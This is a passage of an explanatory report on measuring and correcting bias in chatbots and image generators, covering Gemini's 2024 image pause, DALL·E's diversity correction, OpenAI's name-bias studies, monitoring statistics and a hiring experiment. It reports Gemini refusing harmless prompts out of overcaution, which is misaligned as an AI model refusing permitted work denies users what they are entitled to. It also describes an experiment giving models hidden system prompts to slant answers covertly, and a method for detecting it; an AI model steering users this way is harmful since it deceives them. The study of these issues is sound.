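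Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with pride, are harder to moderate. A chatbot usually doesn't know whether its user belongs to the group. Asking would be intrusive, and the user could easily lie. Members of a group also disagree about such words, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) concludes that automated moderation fails to capture these differences. A rule that permits a slur whenever the user claims the word as their own would offend some of the people the rule was meant to respect.

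### Rewriting instead of blocking

*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) argues for transforming content to suit the individual instead of suppressing it. In a chatbot, this would make false alarms less harmful, but it would not correct the biased replies that ShieldGemma let through, because the software rewrites only what the filter flags.

The user never sees the first version, so a writer whose gay character has become "a man" may not realise that the filter intervened. If the filter flags harmless stories about gay people more often than other harmless stories, rewriting them would gradually remove gay characters from the chatbot's fiction. Neither audit of moderation services tested rewriting, so a developer who adopts it should compare the text before and after rewriting for each group and check whether the group is still mentioned.

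## Gemini's images and chatbots' stories: correcting who is represented

Representational imbalance usually shows only when someone counts the people in many responses. OpenAI and Google have tried to correct it in images of people. Google's correction failed so publicly in February 2024 that the company stopped its chatbot, Gemini, from generating such images.

### Ten women in fifty stories

Suppose a chatbot writes 50 stories about doctors, and the doctor is a woman in 10 of them. Every story could pass a stereotype filter. To judge whether the share of women could be due to chance, a tester can calculate how many standard errors it is from the reference share. A standard error is the amount by which a share typically varies from one batch of stories to the next.

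distance = (observed share − reference share) ÷ √(reference share × (1 − reference share) ÷ number of stories)

Against an even split, this is (0.2 − 0.5) ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50), or −4.2. Statisticians usually start to doubt that a result is due to chance when this value reaches about 2 in either direction. If a model made the doctor a woman half the time, only about one batch in 84,000 would have 10 or fewer stories with a woman as the doctor.

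One woman in five stories is also 20%, but only 1.3 standard errors below half. The same even-handed model would produce one woman or none in 19% of batches of five, so a user who gets four male doctors out of five has learned very little about the model.

In a very large batch, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If 48% of the doctors in 5,000 stories were women, the result would be 2.8 standard errors below half, though few people would mind the difference. A tester should therefore report the size of the gap as well as the number of standard errors. The formula also applies only if the stories are independent, and 50 stories that reuse the same Dr Chen provide much less evidence than 50 with different characters.

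### Which doctors to compare with

An even split is only one possible reference point. The table compares the same count, 10 women in 50 stories, with several other reference points. The American figures come from AAMC's *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026), and those for other countries come from OECD's *Doctors by age, gender and category*.

| Reference | Share of women | Women expected in 50 stories | Distance of 10 women, in standard errors |
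|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 25 | 4.2 below |
| World population | about 50% | about 25 | about 4.2 below |
| Doctors in the Baltic countries | over 70% | over 35 | over 7.7 below |
| Doctors in the United States | 39.2% | 19.6 | 2.8 below |
| Doctors in Japan and Korea | about 25% | about 12.5 | about 0.8 below |
| Orthopaedic surgeons in the United States | 7.0% | 3.5 | 3.6 above |

The share of women among the doctors in the stories is far too low for a hospital in Latvia, about right for one in Seoul, and too high for a group of American orthopaedic surgeons.

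Matching the stories to the world population would split the characters almost evenly by gender, but their ethnic mix could be very different from a workforce's. If 10 of the 50 doctors were Asian, the stories would match the American profession, in which 20.2% of doctors identify as Asian. But that share is far lower than the roughly three in five people worldwide who live in Asia.

No statistical test can show which of these references to use. A workforce figure reflects whatever kept women out of the profession, so it is a poor basis for a careers leaflet. An even split would suit the leaflet but mislead a reader who wanted to know what an operating theatre looks like today.

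### DALL·E 2 and the world's population

In 2022 OpenAI changed its image generator, DALL·E 2, so that pictures of people would more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* explains that the technique applies when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender, as "firefighter" does. The technique works "at the system level", so it appears to be separate from the image model's training. The announcement gives no further details.

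In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The company did not publish the two percentages behind that figure. If it means 12 times the original share, at most about 8% of users said so before the change, since the later share cannot exceed 100%. The share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%, which would be very different outcomes. The evaluation measured whether users noticed diversity, which is a looser test than whether the images matched the world's population.

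Some of the imbalance came from OpenAI's own safety work. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that removing violent and sexual pictures from the training data created or amplified bias towards certain demographics. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst material. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this change reduced the model's bias against generating women, because the earlier filters had removed a disproportionate share of pictures of women. The correction restored missing training data, so nobody had to decide how many firefighters should be women.

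### Gemini's historical images

Google gave Gemini the ability to generate pictures of people at the start of February 2024. About three weeks later, users on X began posting its pictures of historical scenes with implausible people. The Associated Press described images that showed a Black woman as an American founding father, and Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Nazi era, though it could not verify which prompts had produced them. Other users complained that they could not get Gemini to generate a picture of a white man. Elon Musk, who owns X and a rival AI company, called Gemini's programming racist.

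Google paused the feature on 22 February, one day after the complaints spread widely (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*).

The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, then the senior vice president in charge of Google's search engine, published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

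The second fault was that the model had become too cautious over time, refusing harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. Raghavan gave no examples, but he wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group. When the Associated Press tested Gemini that day, it refused to draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square.

These faults need different repairs. Unjustified refusals are false positives, and a developer can reduce them by making the model or its filter less cautious. The historical images came from using the wrong reference population. Jack Krawczyk, Gemini's product lead, told users that Google designed the feature to reflect its "global user base". That is a sensible reference for an image of a person walking a dog, but not for an image of the men who signed the Declaration of Independence.

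OpenAI's rule for DALL·E 2 would not have prevented this by itself. The prompt "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention race, so a system that checks only for words about race would treat race as unspecified. The software also has to account for what a date, place or event implies about the people in the picture.

Gemini regained the ability to generate images of people later in 2024, with a new image model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* announced that paying users would get the feature first, in English. The company had added test sets, red-teaming exercises and product principles, and it excluded photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depiction of minors. It also told users they could ask for changes to an image they didn't like. The announcement does not explain how Google had changed the correction itself, so outsiders could judge the new version only by trying it.

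### A model that criticises its own answer

Text has the same problem when a user asks a model to name several people. Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models*, asked Flan-PaLM, a Google language model, to recommend some CEOs. It named Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Steve Jobs.

Their method has the model correct its own answer in three steps. The model first writes several critiques of how the answer lacks diversity. It then receives all the critiques as a list and writes several revised answers. Finally, it votes on which revision is most diverse and best answers the question, and the user receives the revision that wins the vote.

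The researchers tested this on requests for people in 105 professions. They measured diversity by entropy, which is higher when an answer is more evenly divided among groups:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is each group's share of the people named, and Σ means adding up the results for all groups. A list of ten men has an entropy of 0. Nine men and one woman give 0.47, and five of each give 1. Entropy is highest when every group has an equal share, so equal shares are its built-in reference. It doesn't depend on which group is larger, so nine women and one man would also score 0.47.

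| Method | Gender entropy | Ethnicity entropy | Requests answered with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.02 | 0.04 | 26% |
| Instruction to be diverse | 0.03 | 0.10 | 24% |
| Critiques and voting | 0.33 | 0.76 | 93% |
| Critiques and voting, with five worked examples | 0.49 | 1.08 | 96% |

Simply telling the model to be diverse made little difference. Critiques and voting helped a lot, but less than the table suggests. The uncorrected model named nobody in response to about three-quarters of the requests (it might answer "Yes" to "Can you name a few CEOs?"), and the researchers gave each of those answers an entropy of 0. Among answers that did name people, the average gender entropy rose from less than 0.1 to about 0.35. That is still an improvement, though the most common gender made up nearly 90% of the average list after the correction.

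Human raters judged the new answers from the version without worked examples to be more diverse than the originals in 89.5% of ratings and more helpful in 91.8%. The helpfulness result is unsurprising, since an answer that names some CEOs is easily more helpful than "Yes".

The researchers also checked whether the method avoided diversifying where it shouldn't. When a user asked for female musicians, it mostly kept to women while varying their ethnicity. Gemini failed to keep to such limits in its historical scenes, but this test was easier because the prompt stated the limit outright.

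The method takes a lot of computation. If the model writes five critiques, five revisions and five votes, it produces 15 extra texts before the user sees anything. Lahoti and colleagues suggest running it in advance to create better training examples, so that a model could give a more varied answer on the first attempt.

### Traits that go together in 650,000 stories

A chatbot could write about equally many men and women and still give most of the office jobs to women. To find such patterns, Le Jeune and colleagues, mostly from the AI testing company Giskard, specified one trait of a story's main character and recorded which other traits the model added.

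The researchers combined 79 traits, such as "Jewish" or "low income", with 36 situations, such as taking a blood test or robbing a grocery store, to make 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated the prompts, and every model answered each one once in each of the ten languages. Three smaller language models then labeled the character's traits in each story by majority vote. On 30 stories that the researchers checked by hand, the models' label contradicted the researchers' label 4.8% of the time.

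With 79 traits, there are nearly 5,800 pairs to test. If none of the links were real and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, almost 290 pairs would look significant anyway. The researchers therefore corrected for the number of tests. For their main counts, they also required a minimum size of effect, which they measured by lift:

lift = share of characters with trait B when the prompt specifies trait A ÷ share of all characters with trait B

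If 10% of all characters have office jobs but 25% of the women do, the lift is 2.5. The researchers kept pairs with a lift of at least 2.

Lift compares a model's stories with one another, so nobody has to decide how many women should have office jobs. But it can't detect a skew that affects every story. If a model made 90% of its characters men whatever the prompt, no trait would stand out as especially male. A trait shared by more than half of all characters can never reach a lift of 2, because the numerator can't exceed 100%. It is therefore still necessary to count the women among doctors, as in the first example.

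Each of the 23 models produced 20 to 45 associations that the human raters considered harmful, along with about 200 benign ones. MiniMax M2.5 had the fewest harmful associations and Gemini 3 Flash the most. All 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts disproportionately often. In stories from 12 models, people in business, finance and law were disproportionately Jewish.

More capable models did no better. Models' scores on a popular leaderboard correlated weakly but positively with the number of harmful associations, so waiting for more capable models is unlikely to solve the problem.

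The count includes very different kinds of associations. All 23 models also linked low income with little education, which the raters called harmful but mostly believed to be common in real life. They mostly did not believe this of the link between finance and Jewish people. A developer could reasonably remove the finance link but hesitate over the education link, since a model that never wrote about poor people with little schooling would hide a real disadvantage. The raters were all in Britain, and about 90% were white, so they may have missed stereotypes that readers elsewhere would recognise.

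The language of the prompt changed both the stereotypes and the characters. About half of a typical model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated, while the link between women and office work appeared in all ten languages.

In Spanish stories that revealed where the main character came from, the character was from Latin America 67% of the time and from Europe 9% of the time. This is close to where Spanish speakers live, though it may surprise readers in Spain. In English stories, characters from Latin America (37%) outnumbered those from North America (33%). The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to represent Latin Americans in the United States may explain this. If so, developers are making a correction that users cannot see, and its effect depends on the language users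 write in. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) used the influence of language deliberately, and found that prompting a model in several languages made the people it named more varied.

Instructions helped only a little, much as in the Flan-PaLM test. In a smaller experiment, asking for "fairness and objectivity" left the number of harmful associations at 94. Telling the models not to rely on stereotypes reduced it to 81, but that drop could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

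The models also judge harm unevenly. When asked to rate the associations, they rated those about religion, age, education and income as less harmful than the human raters did, and those about gender as slightly more harmful. A model that criticised its own drafts might therefore add women to a list but overlook that all the poor characters were uneducated.

### Hidden defaults and hidden corrections

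The case for correcting a model's defaults is that they leave people out when no one asked for that. A user who wants some CEOs to follow has not asked for white men. The Associated Press noted that, without filters, image generators are more likely to show lighter-skinned men when someone asks for a person. Across millions of pictures, a group could almost disappear from the images of whole professions. The uncorrected output also depends on which pictures a company collected and which ones its filters removed, so it is not a neutral record of the world.

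Critics of such corrections can reply that the user asked for a picture and got the company's view of what it should look like. Gemini's images of the founding fathers are an obvious case, but a plausible image can mislead more people. If half the orthopaedic surgeons in a generator's pictures were women, a student might never guess that the American figure is 7%, and the correction would hide the exclusion its supporters object to.

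This is a strong argument for accuracy when a request concerns real people, a historical event or the current make-up of a profession. It is much weaker when the request is for a person walking a dog, because there is no fact to get wrong. Krawczyk made roughly this distinction when he defended variety for open-ended prompts and promised further tuning for historical ones. Many requests fall between the two, such as "a surgeon at work", which could be for a children's book or a report on hospital staffing.

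A separate problem is secrecy, since users can't see whether the software has corrected the model's default or left it alone. A short note beside the image, explaining that the software varied the people shown because the prompt didn't specify who they should be, would be easy to add and would let the user object. US rules on ideological neutrality, covered in a later section, are also relevant to how openly companies make such choices.

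### When the user can choose

Google Translate avoided guessing gender by showing both a feminine and a masculine translation. An image generator can similarly show four pictures of firefighters at once, so that no single picture has to represent the whole profession. Four pictures can include both men and women, but they cannot represent every ethnicity, and someone still has to decide how many of the four should show women.

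Asking the user works better when the answer matters and the user knows it. A teacher who orders 50 exercises about doctors could take a few seconds to choose between an even split and one that matches the national workforce, and that choice would apply to all 50. Asking the same question before making a single picture of a dog walker would be a nuisance. For German soldiers in 1943, the software should not ask, because the historical record already shows who they were.

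When there is nobody to ask, such as when a publisher's software requests thousands of stories overnight, the developer could provide a setting for the reference and draw each doctor's gender at random to match it. With the American workforce as the reference, each doctor would have a 39.2% chance of being a woman, and no story would have to be rewritten afterwards. The draw would control only the overall share of women. The model could still make most of the women paediatricians and most of the men surgeons, and the developer would need another count to detect this.

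## ChatGPT and users' names: measuring bias in delivered responses

A user named Ashley can't tell whether a chatbot would have answered Brian differently, whereas a user who gets four pictures of male firefighters can see the imbalance and object. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI looked for such hidden differences in ChatGPT. It is the most detailed account of bias in real use that a provider has published.

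The title refers to fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research concerned people assessed using software, such as job applicants, but Eloundou and colleagues point out that people may use chatbots more often to write their own CVs than to screen other people's.

ChatGPT can get a user's name in several ways. Its Memory feature stores details from one chat for use in later ones, and the most common memory is the user's name. At the time of the study, ChatGPT had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats. Users can also write a profile, called Custom Instructions, which the model receives with every request. OpenAI includes a message telling the model that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests, but a name could still influence an answer that never mentions it.

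### Replaying real prompts under different names

The researchers ran a counterfactual test on 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers wrote in late 2023 and early January 2024. Software removed personal information from the prompts, and six OpenAI models then answered them as if the user had a name typical of women or of men. Other comparisons used names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans.

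The researchers used only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next. The models wrote new responses for the study, so the results show how they would answer real prompts, not what the original users received. This test would not detect bias that builds up over a long conversation, like the biased replies in polite conversations that ShieldGemma let through.

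One public prompt asked for five projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering answers varied with the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the mix became the same for both names. This sensitivity to wording is a good reason to test many prompts instead of a few revealing ones.

Even a chatbot that ignored names would sometimes appear to stereotype. If it chose education half the time for everyone, then in 25% of pairs the woman would get education and the man engineering. In another 25%, they would get the reverse. The researchers therefore calculated:

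net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

The net rate for this chatbot is 0. If it instead suggested education to 70% of women and 40% of men, 42% of pairs would fit the stereotype (0.7 × 0.6) and 12% would reverse it (0.3 × 0.4), for a net rate of 30%. In the real data, pairs reversed a gender stereotype only about a tenth as often as they fit one, so chance explains little of what the researchers found.

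### GPT-4o reads the private chats

OpenAI used GPT-4o to compare the responses, which reduced the number of private chats its staff had to read. At first, the researchers told GPT-4o which response was for which group, and it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often gave the same label when they swapped the groups, which was contradictory.

They then hid the groups and had GPT-4o either identify which response would stereotypically go to a woman and which to a man, or answer that the pair contained no harmful stereotype. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, in case it favoured the first response.

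To check these judgements, the researchers recruited people online to rate responses to public prompts, so the raters saw no private chats. The table compares GPT-4o's ratings with the average human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column gives the share of pairs on which GPT-4o and the human raters agreed about the direction of the stereotype.

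| Comparison | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 41.8% |

When both raters score a pair close to neutral, it matters little whether they agree about direction. But the correlation of 0.34 on the Hispanic comparison is weak, so the study provides much better evidence about gender than about Hispanic users. Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison and 0.82 on gender, which suggests that a provider should choose its judge separately for each group.

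The gender check used only 50 pairs, which the researchers chose to cover the full range of ratings. In ordinary chats, nearly all pairs are close to neutral, so the correlation would probably be lower. The net rate offers some protection against this, because random false alarms should occur equally often in both directions and cancel out.

### Rates by task and model

On random English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs for every model newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo. That is low, but ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. If a service answered 100 million prompts a day and had the user's name for 15% of them, a rate of 0.1% would mean that the name changed the response in a stereotyped way about 15,000 times a day.

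The rates varied a lot by task, which a single average for all chats would have hidden. GPT-4o sorted about a third of the prompts into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. Open-ended tasks produced the most bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate above 2% when asked to write a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task.

Harmful racial stereotypes generally received lower ratings than gender stereotypes. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of answers, including their accuracy and clarity.

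The researchers also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred responses. On 19 samples of chats chosen partly because they showed bias, the models' bias rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after this training. One prompt was "What is 44:4". Before the training, GPT-4o mini's response to a user named Melissa described a ratio of adults to infants, and its response to a user named Anthony was about chromosomes. After the training, both responses gave the answer to 44 divided by 4, which is 11.

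Gender stereotypes were also about twice as common when the model received the name through Memory as when it received it through Custom Instructions. A company that tested only one of these routes would have a poor estimate for the other.

Some differences show only across thousands of responses. To find them, the researchers gave GPT-4o seven prompts at a time, each with two responses, and had it suggest patterns. GPT-4o then merged similar suggestions and checked which response in each pair fitted each pattern better. Responses to women used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. The main character was more often female in stories for women (52.7%). But GPT-4o's ratings of simplicity correlated with people's at only 0.48, and the researchers regard this part of the study mainly as a demonstration of the method.

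### The same measure in 2026

The six models are now old, so their rates are mostly of historical interest. OpenAI still measures name bias, but it reports a different test for newer models. A simulated user writes "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian", the model greets the user by name, and the user then asks for something, such as a fairytale. GPT-4o still judges the differences.

The test has more than 600 prompts, chosen because they often drew biased responses from GPT-4o mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times harder than normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten before publishing. The table shows the figures OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 in 2026, converted to percentages. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025.

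| Model | Published rate | Rate on the test itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.28% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.88% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.12% | 11.2% |

The rate fell and then rose, but the differences are small. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the two models between them. The figures show no clear progress over these four models.

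They also don't show that ChatGPT has become ten times worse since 2024, when the rate on random chats was below 0.1%. In the new test, the user states a name just before making the request, which probably makes it more prominent than a stored name. Dividing by ten is only a rough adjustment. The prompts target GPT-4o mini's faults, so the test could miss a bias that a newer model shows on other requests. The test also compares only men's and women's names.

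OpenAI does not report the measure for every model. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has no result for name bias, although OpenAI published one for GPT-5.4 Thinking two days later. OpenAI presented the GPT-5.6 result only as a chart. Outsiders could follow the trend much more easily if OpenAI published a number and a margin of error with each release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a check that is closer to real use. Before release, the company took de-identified conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of them would comply with its harassment policy, or about 466 violations per million replies before any other safeguard acts. OpenAI could combine this check with the name test by generating each last reply twice, with a different user name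 each time.

Such an estimate is still a forecast, because users may ask a new model for different things. Tests before release can also give conflicting results. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's prepared self-harm tests, but a trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after launch to investigate the discrepancy.

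### Sampling and a daily alarm

Continuous monitoring usually starts with a random sample of delivered responses, because complaints alone, or responses flagged by the output filter alone, would not represent the rest. A classifier then labels the sampled responses, people review some of its labels, and an automatic alert tells the team if the rate of biased responses changes more than chance would explain.

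Manufacturers have long used control charts for such alarms. The chart plots the rate each day between two limits, usually three standard errors either side of normal:

limits = normal rate ± 3 × √(normal rate × (1 − normal rate) ÷ number of responses)

Suppose a company samples 10,000 responses a day and the classifier normally flags 1% of them. One standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, so the limits, three standard errors either side of 1%, are about 0.7% and 1.3%. The alarm goes off if the classifier flags fewer than about 70 responses in a day or more than about 130, which would happen by chance about once a year.

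A fall below the lower limit deserves attention too. The model may have improved, but the classifier may also have stopped working.

A rise to 1.5% would trigger the alarm on about 95% of days, but a rise to 1.2% would trigger it on only about 20%. Combining a week's 70,000 responses narrows the limits to about 0.89% and 1.11%. The weekly check would almost certainly detect the smaller rise, but up to a week late.

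The chart can also miss a serious problem in one task. If 200 of the 10,000 responses are stories and the rate among them jumps from 1% to 10%, the total number of flags rises only from 100 to 118, which is too few to trigger the alarm. Because the name study found the most bias in stories, a company should sample them separately. With 1,000 stories a day, the upper limit would be 1.94%, and a rate of 10% would clearly exceed it.

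Real traffic varies more than the formula assumes. Students write more essays in term time, and a news event can prompt thousands of questions about one religion. A team should therefore set its limits from several weeks of its own data and investigate an alarm before concluding that the model has changed. When GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a hate test, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4, OpenAI investigated and found that the lower score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. If the bias is real and serious, the company can return to the previous version of the model. British government guidance, covered in a later section, discusses doing this automatically.

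### Correcting the rate for classifier errors

The share of responses that a classifier flags is not the share that are biased, because it includes false positives and leaves out missed bias. The two are related as follows, where the detection rate is another name for recall:

flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

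true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

If the classifier flags 3% of responses, wrongly flags 2% of unbiased ones and detects 95% of biased ones, the true rate of biased responses is (0.03 − 0.02) ÷ (0.95 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. The uncorrected 3% is nearly three times the true rate.

The correction is only as good as the error rates that go into it. The false positive rate matters most when bias is rare:

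| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed detection rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 95% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 95% | 1.1% |
| 2.5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 85% | 1.2% |

Raising the false positive rate from 1.5% to 2.5% cuts the estimate by two-thirds, while a ten-point change in the detection rate hardly affects it. People would have to review about 3,000 unbiased responses to measure a false positive rate of 2% to within half a percentage point. These responses should come from the service's own traffic, since a classifier's error rates can differ greatly between datasets.

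Measuring the detection rate is harder. In the example, the classifier leaves about 9,700 of the 10,000 responses unflagged, and only five or six of those are biased. A reviewer who read 500 of them would probably find no biased ones. Running the classifier on a separate set of responses that people have already labelled as biased is more practical, though these may be easier to detect than the ones it misses in real use.

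### Monitors that inflate or hide a problem

A study of bias against homeless people shows how inaccurate an uncorrected monitor can be. In *Not in My Backyard*, Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025) wanted to help charities in American cities track public attitudes towards shelters. They collected posts from Reddit and X, news articles and records of council meetings, and three trained annotators labelled 1,698 of the texts. Six language models then labelled the same texts, using 16 categories that could overlap.

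The models' accuracy was moderate at best. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 had an average F1 of 43 across the categories and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B had 32. The researchers also compared how often the model and the annotators found each category. The table gives the difference in percentage points, so +10 would mean, for example, that the model found a category in 30% of texts and the annotators found it in 20%.

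| Model | Opposition to housing or shelters nearby | Harmful generalisation | Fact or claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +2.4 | 0.0 | −34.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | +4.0 | +9.8 | −7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.8 | +9.8 | −1.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini | +14.4 | 0.0 | −61.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +15.9 | +20.1 | −55.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +27.4 | +27.2 | −23.2 |

Karr and colleagues warn that gaps of 10 to 60 points change which attitudes seem common. Some gaps were much smaller, especially for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, but every model exaggerated opposition to housing and overlooked factual claims. A city that relied on these labels would think its residents were more hostile and less interested in evidence than they really were.

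F1 was a poor indicator of this. Qwen's average F1 was about 11 points below GPT-4.1's, but Qwen exaggerated opposition nearly seven times as much. A small gap between a model's total and the true total doesn't prove accuracy either, because a model that wrongly flags 50 texts and misses 50 others still gets the total exactly right.

Many of the false alarms came from superficial cues. Of the texts in which at least three models wrongly detected opposition, 32.5% contained a question mark, compared with 9.7% of the texts correctly labelled as containing no opposition. In one of the mislabelled texts, the writer said that everybody wants affordable housing but nobody will give up a garage and a backyard. The writer was arguing for more housing, but five of the six models labelled the text as opposition.

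People wrote these texts, and a chatbot's responses would produce different errors. But a provider that used a small model to save money or keep chats on its own computers could easily have the same problem. A constant error matters less if the provider only wants to detect changes, since the exaggeration would be the same every day.

The monitor then has to stay the same, including its prompt. With three versions of the prompt, Qwen exaggerated opposition by 37.5, 10.2 and 39.8 points. Rewording the prompt could therefore move the rate by nearly 30 points even if the texts stayed the same. Karr and colleagues recommend regular audits against human labels and a maximum acceptable gap.

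### Detecting a shift in ideological slant

Outside researchers can't sample a company's private chats, but they can ask its chatbot the same questions repeatedly. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) uses this method to detect attempts to steer a model's ideology. A provider could easily steer a model by editing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

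The method adapts an existing test for whether two chatbots have the same system prompt. The auditor writes a few general questions about a topic, such as religion, and collects several answers to each. Later, the auditor asks the same questions again. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. It then averages the embeddings in each batch and measures how similar the two averages are.

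Two batches will differ a little even if nothing has changed. To find out how much, the software mixes the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two new batches, and measures the similarity again. It repeats this many times. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits are as dissimilar as the real batches, the probability of getting such a result by chance is about 0.3%. Kröger and Barkett set the threshold for an alarm at 5%.

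In one experiment, researchers gave models system prompts that described them as believers in a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The prompts told the models to let these beliefs influence their answers without mentioning them. Although the questions covered politics in general, the method detected 185 of the 186 changes in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Across this experiment and similar ones with religious prompts and with Grok 4's real system prompt, it detected 444 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where nothing had changed.

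At a threshold of 5%, an auditor who ran one test a day would expect about 18 false alarms a year even if the provider changed nothing. A stricter threshold would reduce them, but the auditor might miss subtle changes.

Changes other than a change in slant might also set off the alarm, such as a provider telling its chatbot to give shorter answers. The false alarm rate doesn't cover harmless edits like this, because both batches in the unchanged comparisons had identical system prompts. Someone would have to read the answers to decide what had happened. The method would also never detect a slant that had stayed the same since the chatbot's release, because it only compares the chatbot's answers with its earlier ones.

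Providers can measure the slant itself. Fox News reported that OpenAI had built an automated system to do so and had found significantly less political bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones. An outside auditor could use the shift test to check whether such a result still holds months later.

### What monitoring misses

Providers usually don't know their users' race, religion or sexuality. The name study avoided this problem by assigning names, but a name is only a rough signal. The study covered two genders and four racial groups but not, for example, age or social class, and it drew its names mostly from American sources.

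Swapping names also leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, but people from different groups write differently and ask about different things. Eloundou and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with limited English. A test that changes only the name on a fluent prompt can't detect this difference in accuracy.

Asking users about themselves would help, but many would refuse, and a leak of the answers could do serious harm. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that companies deploying AI systems responsibly disclose information about their users and how the systems personalise responses. A provider could also pay volunteers to share their chats and backgrounds, although volunteers may not be typical users.

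Monitoring also misses deleted and private chats. The name study included only chats that OpenAI had permission to analyse, all from paying subscribers. Users may well be more likely to delete a chat about their sexuality or immigration status than one about a recipe. If a fifth of all chats were unavailable and 3% of their responses were biased, compared with 1% in the rest, the true rate would be 1.4%, but the measured rate would be 1% however large the sample.

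User reports can't reliably fill these gaps. Users can report a slur, but they can't see how their responses differ from the ones other users get, so they won't report those differences. Even when monitoring finds a biased response, it can't show whether the user acted on it. Researchers have to test that with experiments on people.

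## Experiments on what biased responses do to users

A count of biased responses gives each one the same weight. A stereotyped shortlist that a recruiter acts on can do far more harm than a stereotyped joke that a user skims, but both add one to the count.

Records of users' decisions aren't a reliable measure of that harm either. If recruiters with a biased tool interview fewer Black applicants than recruiters without one, the cause may be the tool, or it may be that employers who already interviewed fewer Black applicants were more likely to buy it. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to a biased system, a neutral one or none, and recording their decisions. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in everything except the system, so a clear difference in their decisions must come from the system.

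### Picking candidates with a biased assistant

Employers often rely on a person to catch a hiring tool's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested how well this works with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. The experiment covered eight well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and eight poorly paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher.

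In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant. People who had rated the work histories beforehand found these four about equally qualified. The fifth candidate clearly lacked the right experience. Names and memberships, such as a role in a Black student union, indicated race.

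The researchers fixed the recommendations in advance, so no AI system ran during the experiment. Participants did one round without recommendations, then three with them, in random order. A neutral set recommended one white candidate and one non-white candidate. A severely biased set recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers had three language models rank CVs against job descriptions and copied the rate at which the models preferred white candidates. Some participants saw the same bias with the groups reversed.

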